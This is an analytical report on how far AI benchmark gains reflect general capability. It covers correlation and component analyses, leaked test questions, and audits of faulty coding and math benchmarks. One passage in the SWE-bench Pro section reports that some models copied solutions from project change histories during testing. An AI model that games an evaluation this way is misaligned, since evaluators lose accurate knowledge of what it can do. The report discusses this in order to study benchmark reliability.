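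This is nearly the opposite of what the simplest version of the view predicts, since programmers can test code but have no similar test for whether a message is well written. The comparison is loose, because the coding tasks may have been longer and the classifier may have accepted an adequate message more readily than an adequate program. But it suggests that the size and complexity of the system around a task matter at least as much as whether a computer can check the result.

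### Professional work that experts judge

GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025, offers more direct evidence about work that can't be checked automatically. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built it from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. The tasks take experts four to seven hours, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. Other experts compared the results without knowing which came from AI, spending about an hour on each question.

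Patwardhan and colleagues found that frontier models were improving roughly linearly and that the best were approaching the quality of experts' work. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models improve only on tasks that can be marked automatically. One Useful Thing reports that the models lost mainly because they formatted their work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly, rather than because they made factual errors.

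But GDPval tasks are self-contained. SemiAnalysis, a company that researches chips and AI, objects that every prompt includes all the details the model needs, whereas finding those details is a large part of real work. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis also reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. GDPval therefore shows that models can improve at tasks that people judge, but not that they can figure out what a job requires.

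SemiAnalysis released its own test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering, and the agent works in a simulated workplace. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Each model attempts each task three times, and its score is the average success rate per attempt, with every field weighted equally.

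Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, so some of their failures were not due to a lack of ability. Astra ranks first if the three fields where the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) are excluded.

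Models can do some legal work, despite the zero in law on GDPx. On *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of tasks that professionals expected to take one to two hours, the best model in January scored 25.9% on the legal tasks. Later models scored zero in law on GDPx, so the difference must come largely from how hard the tasks are or how strictly SemiAnalysis scores them. GDPx is also hard to place on METR's scale, because its usual eight-hour limit is the time an agent may use, not the time a person would need.

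A low first score also doesn't indicate how fast scores will rise. OSWorld scores also started at about 12% and then climbed quickly, whereas the top score on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly for four years. SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, which should show whether its scores rise quickly, as on OSWorld, or slowly, as in the early years of ARC-AGI-1.

### From faster coding to finished products

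Gains on individual tasks can also lead to smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. This gap could arise even if all the extra code were useful, though some of it may not have been. If writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the total work per release falls to 64% + 36%/2.8, or about 77% of what it was. The same people can then produce 30% more releases.

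OpenAI expects a similar effect in its own research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' time and limiting progress. One such task is choosing which ideas to pursue, and its researchers told the company that agents still lack "research taste". For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reported that some of them described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and that one credited it with key insights. A few interviews cannot establish a growth rate, but they suggest that agents are beginning to contribute to a part of the work that no program can check.

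## Whether scores rise together for a common reason

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, as would be expected if they have one general capability. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks from its database (17 by one count on its page, 15 by another) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and zero means that a model's place on one test does not help predict its place on the other.

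Test scores also correlate across subjects. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. This small gap does not prove that progress has a common cause, though one might expect a much bigger gap if progress in each subject had its own cause. Two tests can correlate strongly even when the gains on them are unrelated.

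### Correlation and components in an invented example

Suppose four models came out in 2023 and four in 2025, and all eight took an algebra test and a history test.

| Model | Year | Algebra | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 25 | 45 |
| B | 2023 | 25 | 55 |
| C | 2023 | 35 | 45 |
| D | 2023 | 35 | 55 |
| E | 2025 | 55 | 75 |
| F | 2025 | 55 | 85 |
| G | 2025 | 65 | 75 |
| H | 2025 | 65 | 85 |

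Models with above-average algebra scores also have above-average history scores, and the correlation is r = 0.90.

Researchers use principal component analysis to see how well a single number per model can summarise such a table. They first rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. The first component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Here the two weights are equal, so a model's first component is high if it did well on both tests. The second component is the difference between the two rescaled scores, and it accounts for the rest of the variation.

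With two tests, the variances of the components are 1 + r and 1 − r, or 1.9 and 0.1 in this case. The first component therefore accounts for 1.9/2, or 95%, of the variation. For k tests that all correlate equally with each other, the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Five tests with correlations of 0.875 would give a first component of 90%, and five completely unrelated tests would give 20%.

In this table, the first component's 95% share comes entirely from differences between years, so it is not strong evidence of a single ability. In 2023, models that scored 35 in algebra did no better in history than models that scored 25, and in 2025 the stronger algebra models again did no better in history than the weaker ones. Subtracting each year's average from the scores lowers the correlation from 0.90 to zero and the first component's share to 50%, the lowest possible with two tests. The two scores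 may have risen for separate reasons, for example because one team bought worked algebra solutions while another licensed history textbooks. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extreme possibilities as statistical models. In the first, every benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to all the others. In the second, a single factor accounts for everything the tests have in common. Real scores correlate, which contradicts the first model. But the invented scores also correlate, even though their causes were separate, so ruling out the first model does not establish a common cause.

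Epoch AI warns that this problem affects its own correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

### How much one number accounts for

Several studies have applied these methods to real scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied models released by January 2023. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

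The largest sample is in Kearns's 2025 Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which also summarises a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the ECI, Epoch's index of general capability.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest component or factor |
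|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (three factors, 82% together) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 73% or more |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they depend on which models and tests each analysis included. If the models range from very weak to very strong, the first component will be large almost regardless of what the tests measure. Kearns used by far the most models, but his 19 tests are all multiple-choice parts of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so they provide little evidence of how broad the shared ability is. Epoch AI's tests are more varied, but many scores were missing. It filled each gap using the five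 most similar models, which can make the tests appear to agree more than they do.

Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), and concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". This seems to contradict the other studies, but the factors correlate with each other, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, for example. Part of what another study would call general capability is therefore spread across all three.

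Burnell and colleagues' evidence for the split is also thin. Their factor model scores 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. They attribute the low score to the small sample, and a second method better suited to small samples gave much the same three factors. Still, the reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which score 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next-highest model scores 1.04.

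Ilić and Gignac had more models, starting with 3,862 and keeping 591 after removing near-duplicates. According to Kearns, they tried to group the tests by abilities taken from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They ended up with one general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

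These studies show that one number is a good summary of a model's scores on the usual tests. They don't show why.

### Removing the time trend

Krakauer checked whether release dates explain the pattern. He took the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores against release date, then subtracted the line from the scores. The lines rise by 9 (MMLU) to 34 (MATH) points a year, and release date alone accounts for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores.

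What remains is how far each model was ahead of or behind its time. If the line for MATH gives 50% for a certain month and a model released that month scores 60%, its remainder is +10 points. In the invented example, being ahead in algebra gave no clue about history. In Krakauer's data, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlate positively, with an average of 0.71. The first component's share falls from 90% to 77%, far above what he got by shuffling the scores among the models. (He gives the average correlation before the adjustment as 0.82, but that is also his figure for a different set of eight benchmarks. A 90% share requires about 0.88.)

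Models that were better at mathematics than others released around the same time were usually also better at code and general knowledge. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that test scores correlate only because later models are better at everything.

The test doesn't rule out other explanations, however. Developers often release a small, cheap model alongside their best one. The small model will fall below the line on every benchmark, which produces a correlation unrelated to release dates. Fitting a straight line also can't remove a bend in the trend. If scores on all five benchmarks jumped when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, models released after the jump would tend to be above the line on all five. The sample is also small, with 19 models from a handful of companies, and the scores come mainly from the companies' own reports.

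### Whether the common factor has weakened

Krakauer called his paper *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* because he thinks the general factor, G, peaked around early 2024. To show this, he splits the models by period and analyses four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
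| Since September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The 64%, which has attracted attention because it coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, is very weak evidence of a common cause. With so few models, even unrelated tests produce a large first component by chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, the first component reached 64% or more about one time in twenty, and that would happen more often with four models. He acknowledges that the result for the last period is only descriptive and cannot be tested.

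He puts more weight on the five-benchmark version, in which the share falls from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second, with seven models in each. He attributes the fall to companies specialising, and argues that the time trend can't explain it because each period is only about six months long. But the first period lasted 13 months, and his own trend line on MATH rises by about 37 points in that time. The time trend may therefore again account for some of the 92%.

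Saturation could also have produced the fall. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as scores bunch near the ceiling, more of the remaining difference between models is noise. If the real correlation between any two of the five tests was 0.90 in both periods, but noise grew from almost nothing to a fifth of the variation in each test's scores, the measured correlation would drop to 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. The first component's share of the variation would then drop from 92% to 78%, which is almost exactly the fall Krakauer found, without any specialisation.

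When he instead adds the models one by one in order of release, the first component of the four-benchmark set never drops below 90%. He thinks the recent decline doesn't show in this version because it includes so many earlier models. He may be right, but a decline in the general factor is only a possibility for now, because the evidence for it comes from very few models.

### Model size and training computation

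Size is the other obvious reason why some models beat others at everything. To measure its effect, Kearns used an S-shaped curve to predict each task's score from the model's number of parameters, then correlated the variation that the curve didn't explain. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the agreement between tests, but much of it remains.

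Parameter count is only a rough guide to the computation used to train a model, because developers can train a small model for longer. It also predicted some scores poorly, explaining only 12% of the variation on a logic task about who is lying, compared with 52% on a task about humorous misspellings of names.

Ruan and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because their 77 models belong to 21 families. Models in a family, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2, share most of their design and training data and differ mainly in scale. Within each family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation (R² above 0.9). Some families get more capability than others from the same amount of computation.

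This is the best evidence among these studies for a real common cause, because a larger training run raises the scores without separate work on each subject. It is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate, also based on families of models, that each tenfold increase in computation brings a fairly regular gain in capability.

The components also helped predict results on tests that weren't used to build them. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tests, which require a model to act in many steps. They describe the prediction as precise and say programming ability mattered most. So scores on simple tests can predict performance on more complex work, though both kinds of test already existed and GPT-4's results were known.

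These results mostly cover base models from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since put much more effort into later stages of training, where they can choose which skills to train. None of the studies controls for date, model size and training computation at once, so it is unclear how much of the correlation these factors explain.

### What the general component leaves out

Epoch AI also found a second component, which was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they do better than expected at operating computers and office tasks, and worse than expected at understanding video and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

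Epoch AI notes that this matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents. If so, a developer's choices can raise some scores more than others, which should not happen if developers can only raise one general ability. But the effect is small compared with the general component. Claude models also improved at mathematics, though less than expected from their other scores.

Krakauer looked for similar patterns by subtracting the first component from the scores on his five benchmarks. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). Correlations between benchmarks from different pairs were mostly strongly negative, as low as −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models that are better at hard reasoning are partly worse at routine procedures.

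The negative correlations come largely from the arithmetic. The differences between a pupil's five marks and her own average must add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. Subtracting a first component with nearly equal weights does almost the same thing to each model's scores. With five tests, it makes the average correlation between the remainders about −1/4, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

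The grouping itself is more believable, because it also appears in the scores with only the time trend removed, where nothing forces correlations to be negative. In those scores, GSM8K correlates at 0.90 with HumanEval but at 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. But the groups may reflect difficulty rather than two kinds of skill. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier tests, and their scores rose early and levelled off while scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond were still climbing. Models with a single ability would produce some of this pattern, because a linear method like principal component analysis can't fully describe scores that follow S-shaped curves.

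Burnell and colleagues found a clearer example of abilities moving in opposite directions. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). This makes sense, since the training moves a model away from just continuing a text. A change to a model can therefore improve one ability and damage another, although few users would notice the loss in this case.

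### Measurement error

Kearns has a more technical objection to component analysis, which is that it has no place for error. Suppose a model knows the history in a test but loses ten points because the wording of the instructions confuses it. Factor analysis, a related method, allows for this by describing each score as

score = loading × capability + error

Factor analysis models each test score as a shared capability multiplied by a loading, which is how strongly the test depends on that capability, plus an error specific to the test. Principal component analysis has no error term, so if an AI model loses ten points for a reason specific to one test, the loss counts as a difference in capability. Kearns argues that the resulting estimates fit the quirks of the tests used to produce them and therefore predict scores on new tests less well.

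He tested this by leaving out one of his 19 tasks at a time. He estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, related them to the missing task using the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%. His own method, which includes error terms and accounts for model size, had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for component analysis, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks.

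The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, working out from a description of a person's day when they could have done something else. The argument about error is sound in principle, but the experiment doesn't show that it matters much in practice.

Kearns also reports that his method removes the single dominant factor, which he considers a stand-in for model size. In ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, compared with 41% in his model. But the figure was also 41% when he rescaled the scores to allow for S-shaped curves and left size out. The rescaling explains the drop, so the result is weak evidence that the dominant factor is just size.

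Errors specific to one test can't create a large common component, because they make tests agree less, as in the calculation for Krakauer's two periods. Errors that tests share are more of a problem. If every test on a leaderboard uses the same multiple-choice format, a model that handles the format badly will lose points on all of them, and the loss will look like low general capability. Factor analysis wouldn't correct this, because its error terms only cover what is specific to one test.

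### Three possible causes

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to Krakauer. Spearman thought a single mental capacity caused these correlations. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that they would also appear if people had many small abilities and each test drew on an overlapping selection of them. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that one thing causes it.

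For AI models, there are at least three candidates for the cause.

One possible reason scores rise together is that models share a method and developers keep applying more computing power to it. Almost all are transformers, a type of neural network, and learn by predicting text. If larger training runs make this method work better on nearly everything, scores will rise together, and models should also improve at skills nobody has tested. Results for families of models support this explanation.

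Shared training data is another possible reason scores rise together. Krakauer points out that all the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain history, algebra, code and much else. A developer who collects more of this text, or filters it better, will improve many scores at once. Gains on an untested skill would then depend on whether the text covers it. A model might become better at explaining contract law, which many web pages cover, without improving at following a company's unwritten procedures.

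Scores may also rise together because developers are working on every tested skill at the same time. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" world in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the contingent world, the skills are independent and each needs its own work, which developers fund because customers want models that can do many things.

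Suppose a company has ten teams, each responsible for one tested skill, and nothing that one team learns helps another. Every team raises its score by ten points a year. The ten scores will correlate almost perfectly over time, and the first component will be very large. The correlations can remain after Krakauer's adjustment for dates, because a richer company can give all ten teams more money, so its models will score higher than expected for their release dates on all ten tests.

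Suppose an eleventh skill, such as advising a family on a disputed will, has no test and no team. In the deep world it improves along with the other ten, while in the contingent world it stays where it was until someone pays for a team to work on it. The scores on the ten tests are the same in both worlds, so no analysis of them can show which world is real, however large the sample.

AI has had periods that resembled each. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs on many language tasks. Current models are probably somewhere in between. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries may be stronger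 evidence. It adds that developers might spend this money even if training on one skill carries over well to others.

If scores rise together only because developers invest in many skills at once, progress on benchmarks would not necessarily be slower. Developers with enough money could keep improving every skill they can find training material for. But they would have to pay for each gain, so progress would depend on continued investment.

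Epoch AI suggests testing an unusual skill that developers are unlikely to have worked on, using questions that models haven't seen, and checking whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. People also pay more attention to tests on which the best models do badly, which would bias the choice of skill.

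Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern in a grid, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. This suggests that the general component extends to some tasks that developers had little reason to target.

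The grid puzzles in picture form were an exception, with scores that had almost no correlation with the general average (0.09). Those scores did correlate at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, among the six models with scores on both. The 0.09 figure is based on only ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. Two of the models also took the puzzles with reasoning switched off, because they otherwise ran out of room to answer.

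## How much of the gain comes from leaked questions, training to the test and faulty tests

A benchmark score can misrepresent what a model can do. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, raises scores. A model trained on a web page that contains the answer to a chemistry question may reproduce the answer without working it out. Training aimed at a particular test also raises scores, even if none of its questions have leaked. A developer can train a model on thousands of questions in the same format, and the skill it gains may not carry over to other work.

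Faulty tests can raise or lower scores. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, while a marking program that checks too little accepts incomplete ones. Audits of three well-known benchmarks in 2026 found many faults that had been lowering scores, though people who distrust the gains usually have leaked questions in mind.

### What a leak adds to a score

Suppose a model would answer a share p of a test's questions correctly without any leak, and that it has memorised the answers to a random share c of them. Its score S is then

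S = c + (1 − c)p

and its score without the leak would be

p = (S − c) / (1 − c)

For a model that scores 90%, the formula gives these values:

| Share of answers memorised | Score without the leak |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 89% | about 9% |

If a share c of the answers has leaked and a model would have scored p without the leak, the leak adds c(1 − p) to its score, so weak models gain most. With a tenth of the answers leaked, a model that would have scored 0% gets 10%, while one that would have scored 80% gets 82%. The first few points above zero are therefore the least trustworthy part of a rise. The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. If the model would have failed all of them, the leak adds the full c.

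### Ways to detect a leak

One way to estimate c is to write a new version of an old test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The new version, GSM1k, has about 1,000 new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to about eight points lower on GSM1k, which suggests that they had memorised part of the original. The frontier models of the time did about as well on both. The result is now mainly of historical interest because developers have since changed their models and training data.

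A lower score on a new copy of a test is clear evidence of leaked questions only if the copy is as hard as the original. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old test and 82% on the new one, while an older model, trained before either test existed, scores 60% and 57%. The new test is then probably about three points harder, and only the other five points of the newer model's drop are evidence of a leak. With 1,000 questions in each test and scores around 85%, chance alone could easily produce differences of up to about three points.

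Testers can also use questions written after a model's training ended. The AIME, a qualifying exam for the American math olympiad, suits this method because it has new questions every year. Artificial Analysis replaced the 2024 exam with the 2025 exam in its index in August 2025, then dropped the 2025 exam in January 2026, according to its methodology page. A new exam may be easier or harder than the last, and it only protects against leaks until developers train their next models on web pages that discuss it.

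Private tests keep the questions or the answers off the web, but in some cases an AI developer has a copy. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and has their statements and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. Keeping the problems off the web prevents an accidental leak there, but other developers have to trust OpenAI not to train on its copy. Models still improve on private tests, and the four in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* were about as saturated as the public ones.

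### Practice without leaked questions

It is harder to separate training for a test from ordinary learning. MATH came with its own training problems, so its designers expected people to train models on similar questions. OpenAI did something comparable for ARC-AGI-1. It told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 model tested in December 2024 on 75% of the public training tasks. The test tasks had different rules, so this wasn't a leak, but o3 had practised on the same kind of grid puzzle. (A harness designed around one test can have a similar effect without any training, as happened later on ARC-AGI-3.)

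Training on test-like questions can teach a model a useful skill or just a routine. A model trained on thousands of competition problems may get better at algebra, which helps with an engineer's calculations. It may also learn that competition answers are usually tidy whole numbers, which helps only in competitions. Testers can look for such routines by changing the format of the questions while still requiring the same skill.

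Ho and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks that developers had and hadn't reported gives a rough estimate of the effect. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which developers have the most reason to train for. On a benchmark with a slope of 3 on the same scale, that advantage would raise a score from 50% to 59%, or from 90% to 93%. The difference could be due to chance, and it includes any effect of leaked questions as well as training for the test. The comparison would also miss any training that raised scores on both groups equally.

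### SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed audit of a well-known benchmark is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one, the model has to make a program read Python's type hints when it draws a diagram. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a model that writes a working function with another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. One description mentions a single mathematical bug, but the original programmer had fixed three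 at once, and the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks have various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, all of which o3 often failed. One would expect to find tests that reject correct solutions among such tasks. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark, so if nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. This selection was also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since o3 would usually have passed those.

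OpenAI then looked for leaks by using GPT-5 to prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the original repair and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model hadn't been given. Another model rated the replies, and people checked the strongest examples that OpenAI published.

Those examples differ in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the answer. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its exact position in the file, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the repair. GPT-5.2 also gave the right code, but the hint it received described most of the problem, and the repair is only two lines long. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the repair deleted those lines, so they were in the old version of the project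 that every model receives during the test. The quotation shows that Claude had seen the project's code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the answer.

None of this shows how much the leaks raised scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but doesn't say how much more likely. The faulty tests provide one clue, because GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software in question, had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

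Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points. Some of the answers may have been lucky guesses, and a programmer who knew Django well might also have remembered `edit_only`. But leaks may also have helped with ordinary tasks, which this count leaves out. So 6.2 points is a rough estimate, and the true effect could be smaller or larger.

Leaks could account for all of the six-point rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before the audit, since six points is only 30 tasks. They are much less likely to explain most of the earlier rise from 33.2% at launch. The faulty tasks may also have lowered scores by more than the leaks raised them. If the 31 tasks are among the 82 faulty ones, GPT-5.2 failed the other 51 and lost about ten points that a perfect programmer might also have lost.

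### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks. Under the same questioning, models had shown fewer and weaker signs of having seen these tasks, and none could reproduce a complete repair word for word. The best score on the 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit.

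In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents inspected these and ran their tests, then a researcher made the final decision and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the full set). Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the figure at about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a lower figure from a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names.

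Broken tasks alone can't explain the rise. Suppose the engineers were right about all 249 broken tasks and the filter missed none, leaving 482 sound tasks. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%). Even if it passed every broken one, it must also have passed 338 sound ones, or 70%. The earlier best model passed 170 tasks (23.3%), which is at most 35% of the sound ones. The success rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled in eight months.

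The same numbers show that some passes were undeserved or lucky. Only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the 587 passes were on broken ones. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 36 passes were on tasks with other faults. There, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the engineers may have been too strict.

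A model can also find an answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. The calculation above rules out broken tasks as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out copied solutions on sound tasks.

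### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, but many of them had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carries a notice from May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI published a second version a month later, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems that had errors at 42%, more than four times the cautious estimate.

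The original benchmark had 350 problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. The errors were about as common in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) as in the rest (128 of 300).

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The old scores had therefore been too low. If a third of the problems had been impossible to get right, for example, a score of 27%, GPT-5's result in the data behind Epoch AI's index, would have meant success on about 40% of the others. The errors had also made some problems look beyond AI's reach. With its 10% allowance, Epoch AI had concluded that another 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time, and some of those may simply have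 had wrong answers.

The increase is also evidence that memorised answers were not the main source of models' success on the faulty problems. A model that had memorised the old answer key would have repeated the key's errors and lost marks when Epoch AI corrected them. This evidence is imperfect because Epoch AI also reworded some problems, and it doesn't cover leaks of problems that had no faults.

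Ordinary grading faults can also make scores understate ability. Artificial Analysis used to stop programs after 60 seconds when marking SciCode, a scientific programming test, so slow but correct code could fail. In September 2026 it raised the limit to 300 seconds and marked the programs again. Artificial Analysis (2026) also announced corrections to the answer key of a test on long documents.

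### The move to private tests in the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of tests with private questions or hidden answers to 40%, to make the index harder for developers to game. Version 5, in October, was the first in which such tests made up the majority. If scores had depended heavily on leaked public questions, this change should have lowered them, especially for the models that relied on leaks.

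That seems to have happened to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 of the index and by 12 on version 5. On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, though its developer had yet to release the weights, and the best models with released weights had 32. The article concludes that version 5 removed points gained by optimising for public questions.

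The weights on Artificial Analysis's methodology page make that conclusion doubtful.

| Test | Weight in version 4.3 | Weight in version 5 | Private questions or hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 15% | yes |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | 15% | yes |
| CritPt (research physics) | 10% | 10%, harder subset | yes |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | 5% | yes |
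| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | – | 15% | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 10% | no |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 10%, as HLE-Diamond | no |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10% | 5% | no |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15% | no |
| GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR | 25% | – | no |

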